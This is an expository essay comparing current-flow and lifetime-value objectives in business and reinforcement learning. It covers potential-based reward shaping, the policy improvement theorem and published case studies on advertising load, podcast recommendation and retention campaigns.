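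| Discounted change alone: γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | −Φ(s₀) for every policy; over T months, γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) | No amount matters, because margin doesn't count |
| Flow plus undiscounted change: r + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | Lifetime value minus Φ(s₀), plus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of later stocks | $9.73 |
| Level of value: V(s) | Flows with weights (n + 1)γⁿ | About $148 |
| Flow plus discounted change, with Φ equal to the best value | Lifetime value minus the constant V(s₀) | $8.32, even for a manager who looks only at this month |

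### Book value and residual income

Accounting has the same identity, with dividends as the flow and book value as the stock. Book value is the figure that a company's accounts give for what its owners have in it. The identity needs one bookkeeping rule, called clean surplus, under which every gain or loss passes through earnings. If the company issues no new shares, then

closing book value = opening book value + earnings − dividends

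Earnings alone take no account of how much capital the company tied up to produce them. Residual income corrects for this by subtracting interest on the opening book value. Write B for opening book value, B′ for closing book value, d for the dividend and i for the interest rate. Under clean surplus, earnings equal d + B′ − B, so

residual income = d + B′ − (1 + i)B

Multiplying residual income by γ, which is 1/(1 + i), gives γd + γB′ − B. This is the flow plus the discounted change in a potential, here book value. The dividend is multiplied by γ because it arrives at the end of the year. The book values telescope when summed over time, so the opening book value plus the discounted sum of residual income equals the discounted sum of dividends. This result, often called the Preinreich–Lücke theorem, holds whatever the book values are.

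Suppose a company buys a machine for $100, and the machine brings in $60 at the end of each of two years before becoming worthless. The company pays all of this out as dividends, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. The dividends are worth $104.13 today. The accountant has to decide what value to give the machine after one year:

| Book value after one year | Residual income, year 1 | Residual income, year 2 | Worth today |
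|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0 | $5 | $4.13 |
| $0 | −$50 | $60 | $4.13 |
| $500 | $450 | −$490 | $4.13 |

Adding the opening book value of $100 gives $104.13 in every row. Marking a used machine up to $500 is absurd, but the large gain this creates in the first year is followed by an equal loss, plus interest, in the second.

*Earnings, Dividend Policy, and Present Value Relations* (Lehmann, 1991) proves a more general version. It applies to any stock and flow that follow the same accumulation rule, and it allows for uncertain dividends and for investors who demand a reward for risk. Lehmann cites earlier work by Ohlson for the case with a constant interest rate and no risk premium. The stock's discounted value must shrink to zero, which corresponds to the requirement that Φ be bounded.

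Lehmann also warns that an analyst can't use a result about arbitrary stocks and flows to determine which ones are useful for valuing a company. Potential shaping has the same limitation. The theorem holds whether Φ is $50 or $168.07, but only the second value gives a short-sighted manager the right incentive.

### Schemes that end early

An owner who keeps the machine for both years has no reason to care which book value the accountant picks, but a manager who earns a share of residual income and leaves after the first year would much prefer $500. The guarantee therefore depends on the manager staying for the second year's loss.

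The same problem arises in reinforcement learning because training runs are finite. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) explains that a run of T steps leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) in the total. The final state depends on the policy, so this term can change which policy is best.

The usual remedy, which Grześ proposed in 2017, is to set Φ to zero in every final state. This makes sense when the subscriber leaves, since a former customer is worth nothing in the example. But if a bonus scheme ends after twelve months with the subscriber still paying, the manager loses $168.07 in the last month. This is correct if the firm wants to maximise twelve months of margin. If it wants to maximise lifetime value, it should keep the final stock in the score as an estimate of what the subscriber will bring in later.

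Setting the final potential to zero can also remove the guidance that shaping was meant to provide. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task whose only reward comes from reaching a goal. With a final potential of zero, every run that misses the goal gets the same total, however close it came. The paper's method therefore keeps the final potential to speed up learning, although this may change the best policy.

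### Forecasts that change

The proof above uses a fixed Φ, but firms revise their forecasts. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that potential shaping still works if each month's opening stock is valued with the same forecast as the previous month's closing stock. Each revision then enters the score once, in the month it happens, and its effect later cancels.

Suppose instead that the firm values the subscriber at $168.07 at the end of March, then adopts a new forecast and values her at $200 at the start of April. The two figures no longer cancel, so the manager loses $31.93 in April, or $31.61 discounted to the start of March, for each subscriber who stays through March. The manager bears no such charge for subscribers who leave in March, so the scheme now penalises retention.

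Programs that learn from stored records are prone to this mistake. Bahrpeyma describes how a program may use its latest forecast to recalculate the closing stock in an old record but leave the opening stock unchanged. Recalculating both with the same forecast restores the correct form. But the shaped reward then changes every time the forecast is revised, and the theorem doesn't show how well a program will learn from a reward that keeps changing.

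The forecast also must not depend on the action the firm is about to take. If Φ differs between "make the offer" and "don't", subtracting it no longer lowers the value of both actions equally. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) shows that the program then has to add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates before comparing the actions.

### What shaping does to a learning program

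The theorem concerns which policy is best, but a learning program may take a long time to find that policy or never find it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows how shaping affects Q-learning. It compares two programs that each keep a table with one estimate of Q for each action in each state. One receives the shaping reward, while the other doesn't but starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s) for each state s. If both go through the same experiences, they make identical corrections to their tables.

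This is because each correction depends on the gap between the current estimate and its target, which is the reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. In the program with the higher starting values, the next state's estimate adds γΦ(s′) to this gap and the current estimate subtracts Φ(s). Together, these changes equal the shaping reward that the other program receives. The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s). Since this difference is the same for every action in a state, programs that choose by comparing the estimates for different actions behave the same way.

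For such a program, Φ works as a first guess that experience gradually corrects, but a poor guess can still slow learning. Wiewiora notes that when a program has to find a goal, starting with estimates that are too low can make the learning time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If actions have predictable results and the starting estimates are too high, the learning time grows polynomially, which is far less steep.

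Bahrpeyma cautions against extending this equivalence to neural networks, where correcting one estimate also changes others, or to programs whose choices depend on the absolute size of the estimates. In 2025, Müller and Kudenko found that adding the same constant to Φ in every state improved the results of shaping in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks instead of tables, even though this shift should not change the ranking of policies.

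## When do the two objectives choose different actions?

Knowing what a subscriber is worth matters only if it changes what the firm does. The paid extra in the running example gains $5 this month but costs $8.32 in expected future value, so the two objectives favour different actions. If a gentler sales pitch lowered the subscriber's chance of staying from 95 to 93 per cent instead of 90, the loss would be 0.99 × 0.02 × 168.07 = $3.33, which is less than the $5 gain. A manager paid on this month's margin would still make the offer, and a manager paid on lifetime value would now make it too.

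### The condition for disagreement

Call the action that brings in more this period a, and an alternative b. A current-flow objective picks a. A stock objective prefers b when Q(s, b) is larger than Q(s, a), that is, when

r(s, b) + γE[V(s′) | b] > r(s, a) + γE[V(s′) | a]

Here E[V(s′) | b] is the average value of the next state if the firm takes action b. Collecting the rewards on one side gives

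γ(E[V(s′) | b] − E[V(s′) | a]) > r(s, a) − r(s, b)

The left side is the discounted future value that the firm saves by taking b, and the right side is the current flow it gives up. With more than two actions, the objectives disagree if any alternative to the highest-flow action satisfies this condition.

The right side is positive because a brings in more now than b, so the objectives agree whenever the left side is zero or negative. The left side is zero if the choice doesn't affect the next state, as when a firm decides whether to charge a final fee to a customer who has already left for good. It is negative if a also leads to the better state, as when a shop repairs a checkout page that was losing sales and annoying customers. If a damages the stock, the objectives still agree unless the damage exceeds the immediate gain.

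With only two states, subscribed and gone, the left side is the product of γ, the difference in retention and the subscriber's value. The $5 offer therefore becomes a mistake once it lowers her chance of staying by more than 5/(0.99 × 168.07), or about 3.0 percentage points. For a business customer who brings in $100 a month, with all other terms the same, the limit is 0.3 points. A sales pitch that is harmless on small accounts can therefore be an expensive mistake on large ones, even if it lowers retention by the same amount on both.

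The same inequality applies to spending on a customer. In the first version of the example, a $3 price cut raised retention from 90 to 95 per cent, and a subscriber who gets the cut every month is worth $117.65. Withholding the cut for a month gains $3 and loses 0.99 × 0.05 × 117.65 = $5.82, so the cut is the better choice only under the stock objective.

### Return and survival

Zhang, Zhao and Huzhang (2022), in *Exploit Customer Life-time Value with Memoryless Experiments*, build a method around this trade-off. They work at Alibaba and wanted to decide when to send promotional messages to the phones of a large shopping app's users. A message may earn a click, but it may also arrive during a meeting and prompt the customer to switch messages off, after which the app can't reach her that way again.

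They describe each day's sending strategy by two numbers, the expected return r (here, clicks) and the probability p that the customer still accepts messages at the end of the day. They also assume that customers are memoryless, so that one who survives today is worth exactly as much tomorrow as she was this morning. Writing g for that worth, g = r + pg, and so

g = r/(1 − p)

This is the geometric formula again, with p in place of γρ. The best strategy is the one with the highest r + pg, but g depends on which strategy the firm follows, so the firm doesn't know g in advance. Zhang and colleagues guess a value for g, find the strategy with the highest r + pg at that value, and compare the result with the guess. If the result is higher, the guess was too low, and if it is lower, the guess was too high. They halve the range of possible values each time, which soon narrows it to the true g.

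When p includes the discount factor, leaving the subscriber alone has a return of 10 and a p of 0.9405, while making her the offer has a return of 15 and a p of 0.891.

| Guess for g | Leave her alone | Make the offer | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $104.05 | $104.10 | Raise the guess |
| $200 | $198.10 | $193.20 | Lower the guess |
| $150 | $151.08 | $148.65 | Raise the guess |

The guesses of a subscriber's value converge to $168.07. A firm whose guess is below about $101 will make the offer, even though it is trying to maximise lifetime value. If the guess is zero, the firm's objective is the same as the current-flow objective.

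Zhang and colleagues compared their method with a greedy one that maximises click rate and ignores the risk of a customer switching messages off. In one comparison on historical data, with 500 possible sending times and at most 10 messages a day, the greedy method got 41.0 clicks per hundred messages and theirs got 34.9. But under the greedy method customers accepted an average of only 1.43 messages before switching them off, against 2.42 under theirs, so it got fewer total clicks per customer (0.588 against 0.846). These totals seem to rest on the same predicted probabilities that their method optimises, which would make its higher total almost guaranteed.

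A one-month test on live customers is better evidence. Compared with the greedy method, lifetime clicks rose by 10.1 per cent and the number of messages customers accepted by 14.7 per cent, which implies that clicks per message fell by about 4 per cent. The value of goods sold rose by 5.1 per cent, though the paper's introduction reports a 10 per cent revenue gain, which doesn't match this figure. A manager judged on click rate would have kept the greedy method even though it produced lower sales that month, so whether the objectives disagree can depend on which current flow the firm measures.

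The memoryless assumption leaves out gradual irritation. A customer who has ignored thirty badly timed messages is treated the same as one who has received none, as long as she hasn't switched them off.

### Users who drift away and come back

Many people who stop using an app haven't left for good. Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) model this in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*. Whenever a user opens the app, the platform picks an item that brings in some revenue and makes her more or less satisfied. If she is active now, she returns next period with a probability f that rises with her satisfaction. If she has skipped a period, that probability is multiplied by 1 − c, where c is the friction. When c is 0, an absence doesn't change her chance of returning, and when c is 1, she never returns after skipping a period. Friction might be high because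 the app can't send notifications, or because its users tend to get absorbed in a more addictive rival.

In one of their examples, the discount factor is 0.9. A dissatisfied user quits, a moderately satisfied user returns with probability 60 per cent, and an enthusiast returns with probability 99 per cent. Ordinary content brings in 1 unit of revenue and leaves satisfaction unchanged, and the platform can trade revenue for satisfaction one for one. Suppose the platform can either turn a moderately satisfied user into an enthusiast by giving up 4 units of revenue in a single period, or earn 4 extra units from her and lose her.

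Without friction, the user turns up in each later period with the same probability f, so keeping her at a steady level of satisfaction is worth 1 + f(γ + γ² + …), which is 1 + 9f. With complete friction, she has to return every time without a break, so she is worth 1 + γf + (γf)² + …, or 1/(1 − 0.9f). That gives the following totals:

| What the platform does | Worth with no friction | Worth with complete friction |
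|---|---|---|
| Takes 4 extra units now and loses her | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Keeps her moderately satisfied | 6.40 | 2.17 |
| Gives up 4 units now, then keeps her enthusiastic | 5.91 | 5.17 |

A platform with a current-flow objective picks the top row in both columns. With a stock objective, it keeps the user moderately satisfied when there is no friction and makes her an enthusiast when there is complete friction. Complete friction lowers what the platform earns from 6.40 to 5.17, but the user gets better content and returns more often. Losing an unhappy user matters more to the platform when she might never return than when she will probably be back next week. Raising her chance of returning from 60 to 99 per cent is worth 3.51 units without friction and 7.00 with complete friction.

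A small change in the amounts overturns this result. If they were 4.2 units instead of 4, then with complete friction the platform would do best to take the money and lose her (5.20, against 4.97 for investing). The two objectives would then agree, and maximising lifetime value would mean deliberately driving a customer away. Calvano and colleagues also find that friction makes the user better off only if she was already fairly likely to return, since otherwise the platform has little chance of keeping her.

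The paper also proves a more general result that connects this model to the earlier formulas. If a user stays away for k periods, the platform waits k periods longer for all its later revenue, so the next payment is multiplied by γᵏ⁺¹ instead of γ. The platform's problem is therefore equivalent to one in which the user never leaves but the discount factor rises and falls with her satisfaction. Treating users badly has the same effect on the platform's calculation as being impatient. These results are theoretical, and the paper doesn't estimate friction for any real app.

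### Search adverts

The two objectives may choose different actions in advertising, because an extra advert brings in money at once while any annoyance builds up slowly. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) calls engagement and revenue "critical, yet often conflicting objectives".

Making a search engine worse can increase its use as well as its revenue. In 2012 Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft described a bug that made Bing rank its results badly. Queries and revenue both went up, presumably because people who didn't find what they wanted searched again and adverts looked more useful next to poor results. A team that judged the change by that period's queries and revenue would have kept the bug.

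Google's search engineers tried to measure the slower effect. An A/B test splits a firm's users at random between the current version of a product and a changed one. If the change concerns adverts, clicks will differ both because the adverts are different and because users who have seen them for months may have become more or less inclined to click on any advert. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, call this learned change ads blindness or sightedness. It is usually much smaller than the direct effect, so a small seasonal shift in the direct effect can hide it.

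They solved this by showing both groups the same adverts after the test. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned. In terms of the inequality, the test measures the gain in flow, and the period afterwards measures the change in the user's state.

This requires waiting until the end of a test that typically lasts about three months. To follow the learning as it happened, they also compared two groups each day. One was a fresh random sample from a large pool of people who normally saw the old adverts, and it was shown the new ones for that day only. The other had been seeing the new adverts throughout. Both groups saw the same adverts that day and differed only in which adverts they had seen before.

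Hohnhold and colleagues plotted ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts in this way. People's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, which could be higher or lower. According to their conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the direction depended on the quality of the adverts people had seen or clicked, meaning their relevance and the quality of the pages they linked to. The team could then predict this learned change from early measures and judge other advert changes without waiting three months.

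Google acted on these findings. In 2011 it began counting the long-term effect of showing each advert in the auction that decides which ones appear. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited both users and the business. They conclude that "more ads equals more money" may hold in short tests but is misguided in the long run.

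The account gives no revenue figures, so outsiders can't check how much the firm gave up at first or gained later. The tests also measured how willing people were to click but not how often they searched, so they underestimate the loss if annoying adverts also drive people to another search engine.

### Podcasts people try and podcasts they keep

Maximising a flow can also lead a firm to choose badly when nobody is annoyed. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) describes how Spotify chose which podcast to recommend in a banner on its home screen. The existing system picked the show it predicted the user was most likely to listen to right away. But the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep listening to.

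The new system scores a recommendation by multiplying two quantities. One is how much the recommendation raises the chance that the user listens to the show today, compared with not recommending it. The other is

1 + γ(V⁺ − V⁻)

where the 1 stands for today's listen, V⁺ is the number of future days on which she is likely to play the show if she listens today, and V⁻ is the same number if she doesn't. Maystre and colleagues call V a stickiness model. They estimate it from the listening histories of many users, and it varies with both the show and the user's tastes.

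Suppose 10 per cent of users would try a celebrity interview show and play it on 2 more days on average, while 6 per cent would try a daily news show and play it on 10 more days on average. Suppose also that nobody would find either show without the banner. Ignoring discounting, recommending the interview show leads to 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 days of listening per user, and recommending the news show leads to 0.06 × 11 = 0.66. The old system therefore recommends the interview show, while the new one recommends the news show.

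In an A/B test, the new system increased the listening time attributable to recommendations by 81 per cent over 60 days among the users affected. If the old system's predictions were reasonably accurate, it should have produced more immediate listens, which were all it tried to maximise. Listening that comes from these recommendations is a small part of what people do on Spotify. Some of it could have replaced other listening, and the scoring formula doesn't account for that. Maystre and colleagues argue that replacement can't explain the whole increase, because totals such as overall podcast listening also improved in a larger and longer test.

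The model assumes that recommendations don't affect the chance that a user leaves Spotify, so the two systems choose differently only because of habits. In the condition above, the state that changes is the user's relationship with one podcast, and she can remain a loyal Spotify subscriber under either policy.

Ronald Howard invented policy improvement, the underlying method that Pfeifer and Carraway applied to a catalogue firm, in 1960. According to Maystre and colleagues, he said that the mailing of catalogues at Sears, Roebuck had inspired it. Marketing researchers have studied catalogues several times since, including Simester and colleagues in 2006. For news articles, Besbes and colleagues separated the chance that a reader clicks on a story from the chance that she then clicks on another from its page. Spotify draws the same distinction, but over several months instead of a single visit.

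### Twenty-one months of adverts on Pandora

The largest published test of advertising load supports the opposite conclusion, even though it found a long-term loss. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at Pandora, an American internet radio service that plays adverts between songs. The experiment ran from June 2014 to April 2016 and covered almost 35 million listeners. Pandora randomly assigned listeners to nine groups, one for each combination of three, four or six breaks an hour and an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 adverts per break. A larger control group kept the existing schedule of four breaks an hour with an average of 1.5 adverts.

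Listeners heard fewer adverts than these schedules imply, because Pandora couldn't always find an advertiser and because the experiment applied only to its mobile apps. The group with the lightest schedule heard about 2.7 adverts an hour and the group with the heaviest heard about 5.0, compared with 3.6 in the control group.

By the final month, the group with the heaviest advert schedule was listening for 2.9 per cent fewer hours than the control group, and the group with the lightest was listening for 1.8 per cent more. The gap widened for 12 to 15 months before it settled. A 1 per cent increase in adverts reduced listening by about 0.02 per cent in the early months and by about 0.07 per cent by the end. A test that lasted a month or two could have underestimated this effect by a factor of three.

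Most of the lost listening came from people using Pandora less often. About 40 per cent came from listeners who were inactive in the final month, 42 per cent from active listeners who tuned in on fewer days, and 18 per cent from shorter listening on the days they tuned in. A firm can therefore lose much of a customer's value before the customer leaves, and it will miss this loss if it tracks only cancellations.

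But even the full long-run effect is far too small to reverse the decision. Over the whole experiment, listeners on the heaviest schedule heard about 38 per cent more adverts per hour than the control group, and by the final month they listened for 2.9 per cent fewer hours. If the gap in adverts per hour was about the same in that month, Pandora still played this group about 34 per cent more adverts in total. Extra adverts would reduce the total only if a 1 per cent increase in adverts per hour cut listening by about 1 per cent, roughly fourteen times the effect Goli and colleagues found. Heavier advertising also led more people to buy the version without adverts, which cost $4.99 a month.

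If every advert earned the same amount, Pandora would therefore maximise either objective by choosing the heaviest schedule in the test. That assumption is doubtful, because the heaviest schedule left room for about eight adverts an hour and Pandora filled only five. Demand for more space was limited, so additional adverts might have sold for less. Goli and colleagues report no revenue figures. But if the price didn't fall, maximising the stock objective would have meant playing many more adverts, and listeners would have been worse off under either objective.

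Google and Pandora may have reached different results because they earn money differently. Google earns when somebody clicks, so people who learn to ignore adverts reduce its income from every advert on the page. A Pandora listener can't avoid an audio advert by looking elsewhere.

For a given number of adverts per hour, Pandora listeners slightly preferred shorter, more frequent breaks. Two schedules with the same number of adverts bring in the same current returns, so a firm with a flow objective would be indifferent between them. A firm with a stock objective would choose the shorter, more frequent breaks, because even a slight listener preference is enough to break the tie.

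A later Pandora experiment, reported in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, also found that listening is slow to respond. The experiment covered more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on listening took more than a year to settle, while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months. Goli and colleagues also found that Pandora could earn more from subscriptions without losing advertising profit by giving some users more adverts and others fewer, possibly at the listeners' expense.

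### Other cases of agreement

Results from other services suggest that Pandora isn't an exception. Goli and colleagues cite a restaurant-search website where showing slightly fewer adverts didn't change how much people used it. The left side of the inequality is then roughly zero, and the firm should keep the adverts under either objective. They also cite a search engine where more prominent advertising increased use, apparently because people found the adverts informative, so the action with the higher flow also improved the stock.

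Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) argue in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* that users are more sensitive to prices in money than to the number of adverts, and that this helps to explain why most platforms show adverts instead of charging users. The less users react to an extra advert, the less future value a platform risks by adding it.

A 2008 study of American television, which Goli and colleagues discuss, had suggested a much stronger reaction. It estimated that cutting advertising time by 10 per cent could increase the audience by 25 per cent. If that were right, extra adverts would lose money immediately, and both objectives would favour showing fewer. But the study used observational data, in which adverts weren't assigned at random. When Goli and colleagues applied observational methods to Pandora's own records, they got biased estimates, some with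 the wrong sign. For example, more adverts appeared to reduce subscriptions in the records, but the experiment showed that they increased them. A firm that doesn't run experiments can therefore get the left side of the inequality badly wrong and see a conflict between the objectives that doesn't exist.

Subscription businesses have a different reason to expect the two objectives to favour the same actions. In their research review *Economic Recommender Systems*, De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach (2023) say that engagement correlates with retention at subscription services such as Netflix, so a system that raises viewing now may also keep people paying. But people who love a service watch more and stay longer, so the correlation doesn't show that getting someone to watch one more episode will make her stay. De Biasio and colleagues also warn that favouring profitable items too heavily in recommendations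 can damage trust and drive customers away.

Sometimes a choice that seems to sacrifice current returns for future ones only trades one current flow for another. The app company Zedge reports in its undated post *Banner Is Dead* that when it removed small banner adverts, it showed 18 per cent more full-screen adverts and 10 per cent more of the video adverts that users watch for a reward. Its estimate of lifetime value rose by 1 per cent. A manager responsible for banner income would have opposed the change, but the other adverts made up at least some of the loss straight away. The figures are Zedge's own, and a 1 per cent rise in an estimate is weak evidence about how long people will keep the app.

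### Tests that firms don't publish

Outsiders see very few of the tests that firms run. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, a presentation on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, reports that platforms such as Facebook run thousands every day. Suppose a firm tried 1,000 changes meant to improve lifetime value and none had any effect. At the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, about 25 would still look like improvements. If the firm published only those, readers would conclude that long-term objectives work very well.

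Chance isn't a plausible explanation for the effect on Pandora, where the sample was enormous and heavier schedules produced steadily larger losses. It is harder to rule out for the one-month message test, which Zhang and colleagues report without margins of error. But even a sound published result is weak evidence of what typically happens. Spotify's 81 per cent suggests that long-term objectives can help a great deal. To learn how often they help, we would also need results from the attempts that made no difference, or lost money because the forecasts were poor.

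Selection begins well before publication, when firms decide which tests to continue. A change that loses revenue in its first fortnight is often dropped, so a later gain that might have offset the loss never appears in the data. But a firm is unlikely to run a test for 21 months unless somebody already suspects a slow effect. These habits bias the record in opposite directions, and nobody outside the firms can tell which matters more, so counting published disagreements is a poor way to estimate how common disagreement is.

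In some fields, researchers register a trial before it starts, so that there is a public record even if the results are never published. Reiley (2018), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Advertising*, registered the Pandora experiment with hours listened in the final month as its main outcome, but only in April 2018, two years after the experiment had ended. That is too late to show that the researchers chose this outcome before they saw the data, although it is the obvious one to choose.

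Firms also control which numbers researchers can publish. Goli and colleagues thank Pandora for permission to publish and say they agreed with its management to present scientific results without discussing what the company should do. They report listening hours only relative to the control group. Zhang and colleagues likewise report only percentage changes for their live test. Readers can learn from such studies that an action increased a flow and damaged a stock, but they usually can't convert both to dollars, which the inequality requires.

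The platforms are better placed to find out. According to the presentation, Facebook excludes a holdout group of users from all its experiments so that it can measure the combined effect of many changes over the longer term. Comparing this group with other users could show whether a series of changes that each did well in a short test has made people more or less inclined to come back.

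## Whose future behaviour does the forecast assume?

To weigh a gain in margin against a loss of future value, a firm needs to estimate that value, usually from its own records. Those records show how customers behaved when the firm treated them a certain way. A forecast fitted to the records assumes that both the customers and the firm will keep behaving as they did.

### Value under the baseline policy

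The baseline policy is the behaviour that produced the data. Suppose the firm has offered the paid extra to every subscriber every month for years. Its records show a margin of $15 and a retention rate of 90 per cent, so the geometric formula gives 15/(1 − 0.891) = $137.61. The same subscriber is worth $168.07 if the firm never makes the offer. If the firm had made the offer to a random half of its subscribers each month, the records would show a margin of $12.50 and a retention rate of 92.5 per cent, and the formula would give $148.37.

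Working models have the same feature. *Modelling customer lifetime-value in the retail banking industry* (Cowan, Mercuri and Khraishi, 2023) describes one used by a large British bank. It sorts customers into segments, partly by the products they hold, and estimates how likely each customer is to move to each of the other segments within a year. It then predicts what the customer would be worth there and projects this forward five years. The data cover about 21 million accounts between 2018 and 2021. The model has no term for what the bank does, so its probabilities reflect whatever prices and marketing customers met in those years.

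In tests on later data, the model's prediction error was an estimated 43 per cent lower than that of a popular simpler method. This is good evidence that the model predicts customers' behaviour better when the bank carries on as before. But the bank also uses the model to support its marketing campaigns, and if the campaigns change what customers do, the old forecast no longer applies.

### The policy improvement theorem

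Baseline values can still help a firm choose better actions. The firm that always makes the offer values a subscriber at $137.61. If it makes no offer this month and resumes next month, she is worth 10 + 0.9405 × 137.61 = $139.43, a gain of $1.81. This is much less than the gain from dropping the offer for good, but it correctly shows that making no offer is better.

A firm can value each action by assuming that it will follow its baseline policy afterwards. By the policy improvement theorem, if it chooses the action with the highest value in every state, the resulting policy is never worse than the baseline.

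Write V_old for value under the baseline. The new policy picks the action with the highest r(s, a) + γE[V_old(s′)]. The baseline's own action is one of the candidates and scores exactly V_old(s), so the best candidate scores at least that much. (If the baseline picks actions at random, V_old(s) is an average of their scores, and the best score is at least the average.) Therefore

V_old(s₀) ≤ E[r₀ + γV_old(s₁)]

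where r₀ and s₁ are what follows when the firm uses the new policy. The same inequality holds at s₁, so we can replace V_old(s₁) with something at least as large, and then do the same at s₂:

V_old(s₀) ≤ E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V_old(s₂)] ≤ E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V_old(s₃)] ≤ …

As long as values are bounded, the last term shrinks to zero. The rest is the expected discounted sum of rewards under the new policy, which is that policy's value. So V_old(s₀) ≤ V_new(s₀) for every starting state s₀.

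The proof assumes exact values, and errors from too little data can break the guarantee. Maystre and colleagues describe Spotify's podcast recommender as this kind of update to one component of the existing system.

### Why one round may not be enough

In the subscriber example, the firm has a choice in only one state, and it chooses between two actions. Any improvement on "always make the offer" is therefore the best policy, because there is only one alternative. When the firm has choices in several states, an action today may be worth taking only if the firm also changes what it does later in another state.

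Suppose the firm keeps its subscribers on the $10 plan. A few of them know how to use the product's advanced features and would pay $4 a month more for a premium plan, but the firm has never offered them one. It could also train any of the others to use these features, at a one-off cost of $20 each. Retention is 95 per cent throughout.

| Policy | Ordinary subscriber | Trained subscriber |
|---|---|---|
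| Baseline: no training, no premium plan | $168.07 | $168.07 |
| After one round: premium plan for trained subscribers | $168.07 | $235.29 |
| After two rounds: training as well | $211.29 | $235.29 |

In the first round, training looks like a waste of $20, because under the baseline a trained subscriber is worth no more than anyone else. The firm notices that it should offer a trained subscriber the premium plan, but training pays only after the firm recalculates the values with that change. Maystre and colleagues point out that a first recommendation of a podcast may likewise be valuable only if the show is recommended again later.

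Repeating the rounds does reach the best policy if the numbers of states and actions are finite and the values are exact. Suppose the firm changes an action only when the new one scores strictly higher. Each change then raises the value of at least one state and lowers none, so the firm can never return to a policy it has abandoned. There are only finitely many policies, so the process has to stop. It stops when no action beats the current one anywhere, which means that for every state and every action

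V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

Substituting this into itself repeatedly, as in the proof above but with the inequality reversed, shows that V(s) is at least as large as the value of any other policy.

A few rounds can be enough. Pfeifer and Carraway needed only three for their catalogue firm, which has more than 10³⁶ possible policies. But they knew the purchase probabilities, so they could recalculate the values without trying each new policy. A firm that has only its records may have to follow a new policy for a while to learn what customers are worth under it.

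### Predicting value and changing it

A firm can't tell whom to spend money on just from a forecast of what each customer will bring in, even if the forecast is perfect. Yet *Estimating Individual Customer Lifetime Values with R* (Meierer, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that marketers widely use lifetime value for tasks such as selecting customers for a campaign.

Suppose a phone call costs $2 and can affect only whether a subscriber stays this month. The firm is considering three people, each of whom brings in $10 a month:

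| Subscriber | Chance of staying without a call | Predicted value | Chance of staying this month with a call | Net gain from calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | 98% | $335.57 | 98% | −$2.00 |
| Wavering | 92% | $112.11 | 95% | $1.33 |
| Nearly gone | 60% | $24.63 | 50% | −$4.44 |

A firm's retention calls are worth making only to subscribers who are undecided about leaving. If the firm ranks customers by predicted value, it calls contented subscribers who would have stayed anyway. Ranking by risk of leaving directs the calls to subscribers who are almost gone, and a call can remind them to cancel.

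The gain from calling a subscriber depends on her forecast value and on how much the call changes her chance of staying. The firm can't estimate that change from the forecast if it has never called anyone, and records of past calls may be misleading if staff chose whom to call. Sales teams face the same problem. *Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI* (2025) warns that ranking accounts by predicted revenue can send salespeople to customers who would have bought without them.

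A forecast can also go wrong when an action moves new people into a valuable group and the forecast assumes they will behave like those already in it. *Channel Adoption Pathways and Post-Adoption Behavior* (2025) examines a retailer's offline customers who started buying online, some of their own accord and some because of a promotion. A forecast that pooled the two groups overstated the extra value of customers who moved online because of Black Friday by almost 60 per cent, and of those who moved because of a loyalty programme by 80 per cent. The training example is open to the same error. If the trained subscribers in the firm's records taught themselves, they were probably keener to begin with, and a subscriber whom the firm trains may not be worth $235.29.

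### Field experiments on retention campaigns

To prevent cancellations, firms often predict which customers are most likely to leave and send them an offer. In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) used two field experiments to test whether those are the right customers to target. In one, a membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal messages. In the other, a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit for topping up their accounts.

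Ascarza used the results to estimate how much each customer's chance of leaving depended on the offer, given what the firm knew about that customer. She then compared a campaign aimed at the most responsive customers with one aimed at those most likely to leave. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for “Retention Futility”*, targeting by responsiveness rather than by risk reduced churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the customers most likely to leave made more of them leave.

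These figures come from simulations on the experimental data, not from live campaigns run under each rule (Grewal, 2019, *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*). This is less of a weakness than it sounds, because when a firm makes an offer at random, the customers whom any given rule would select include some who received it and some who didn't. The difference in churn between these two groups estimates what the offer would have achieved under that rule. The comparison is fair if the analyst scores each rule on customers whose data wasn't used to fit it.

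Ascarza had already seen an offer meant to keep customers drive some of them away. Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* discusses her earlier work with a mobile phone company that recommended cheaper pricing plans to some of its customers. Within three months, 10 per cent of those who received a recommendation had left, compared with 6 per cent of those who didn't receive one. Perhaps the message prompted people who had been paying without much thought to look at their bills and shop around.

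More recently, *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) reported a similar problem at a subscription shopping service. The service had been messaging every customer whose predicted retention score fell below a cut-off, and some groups responded badly. Choosing customers by the estimated effect of the message worked better.

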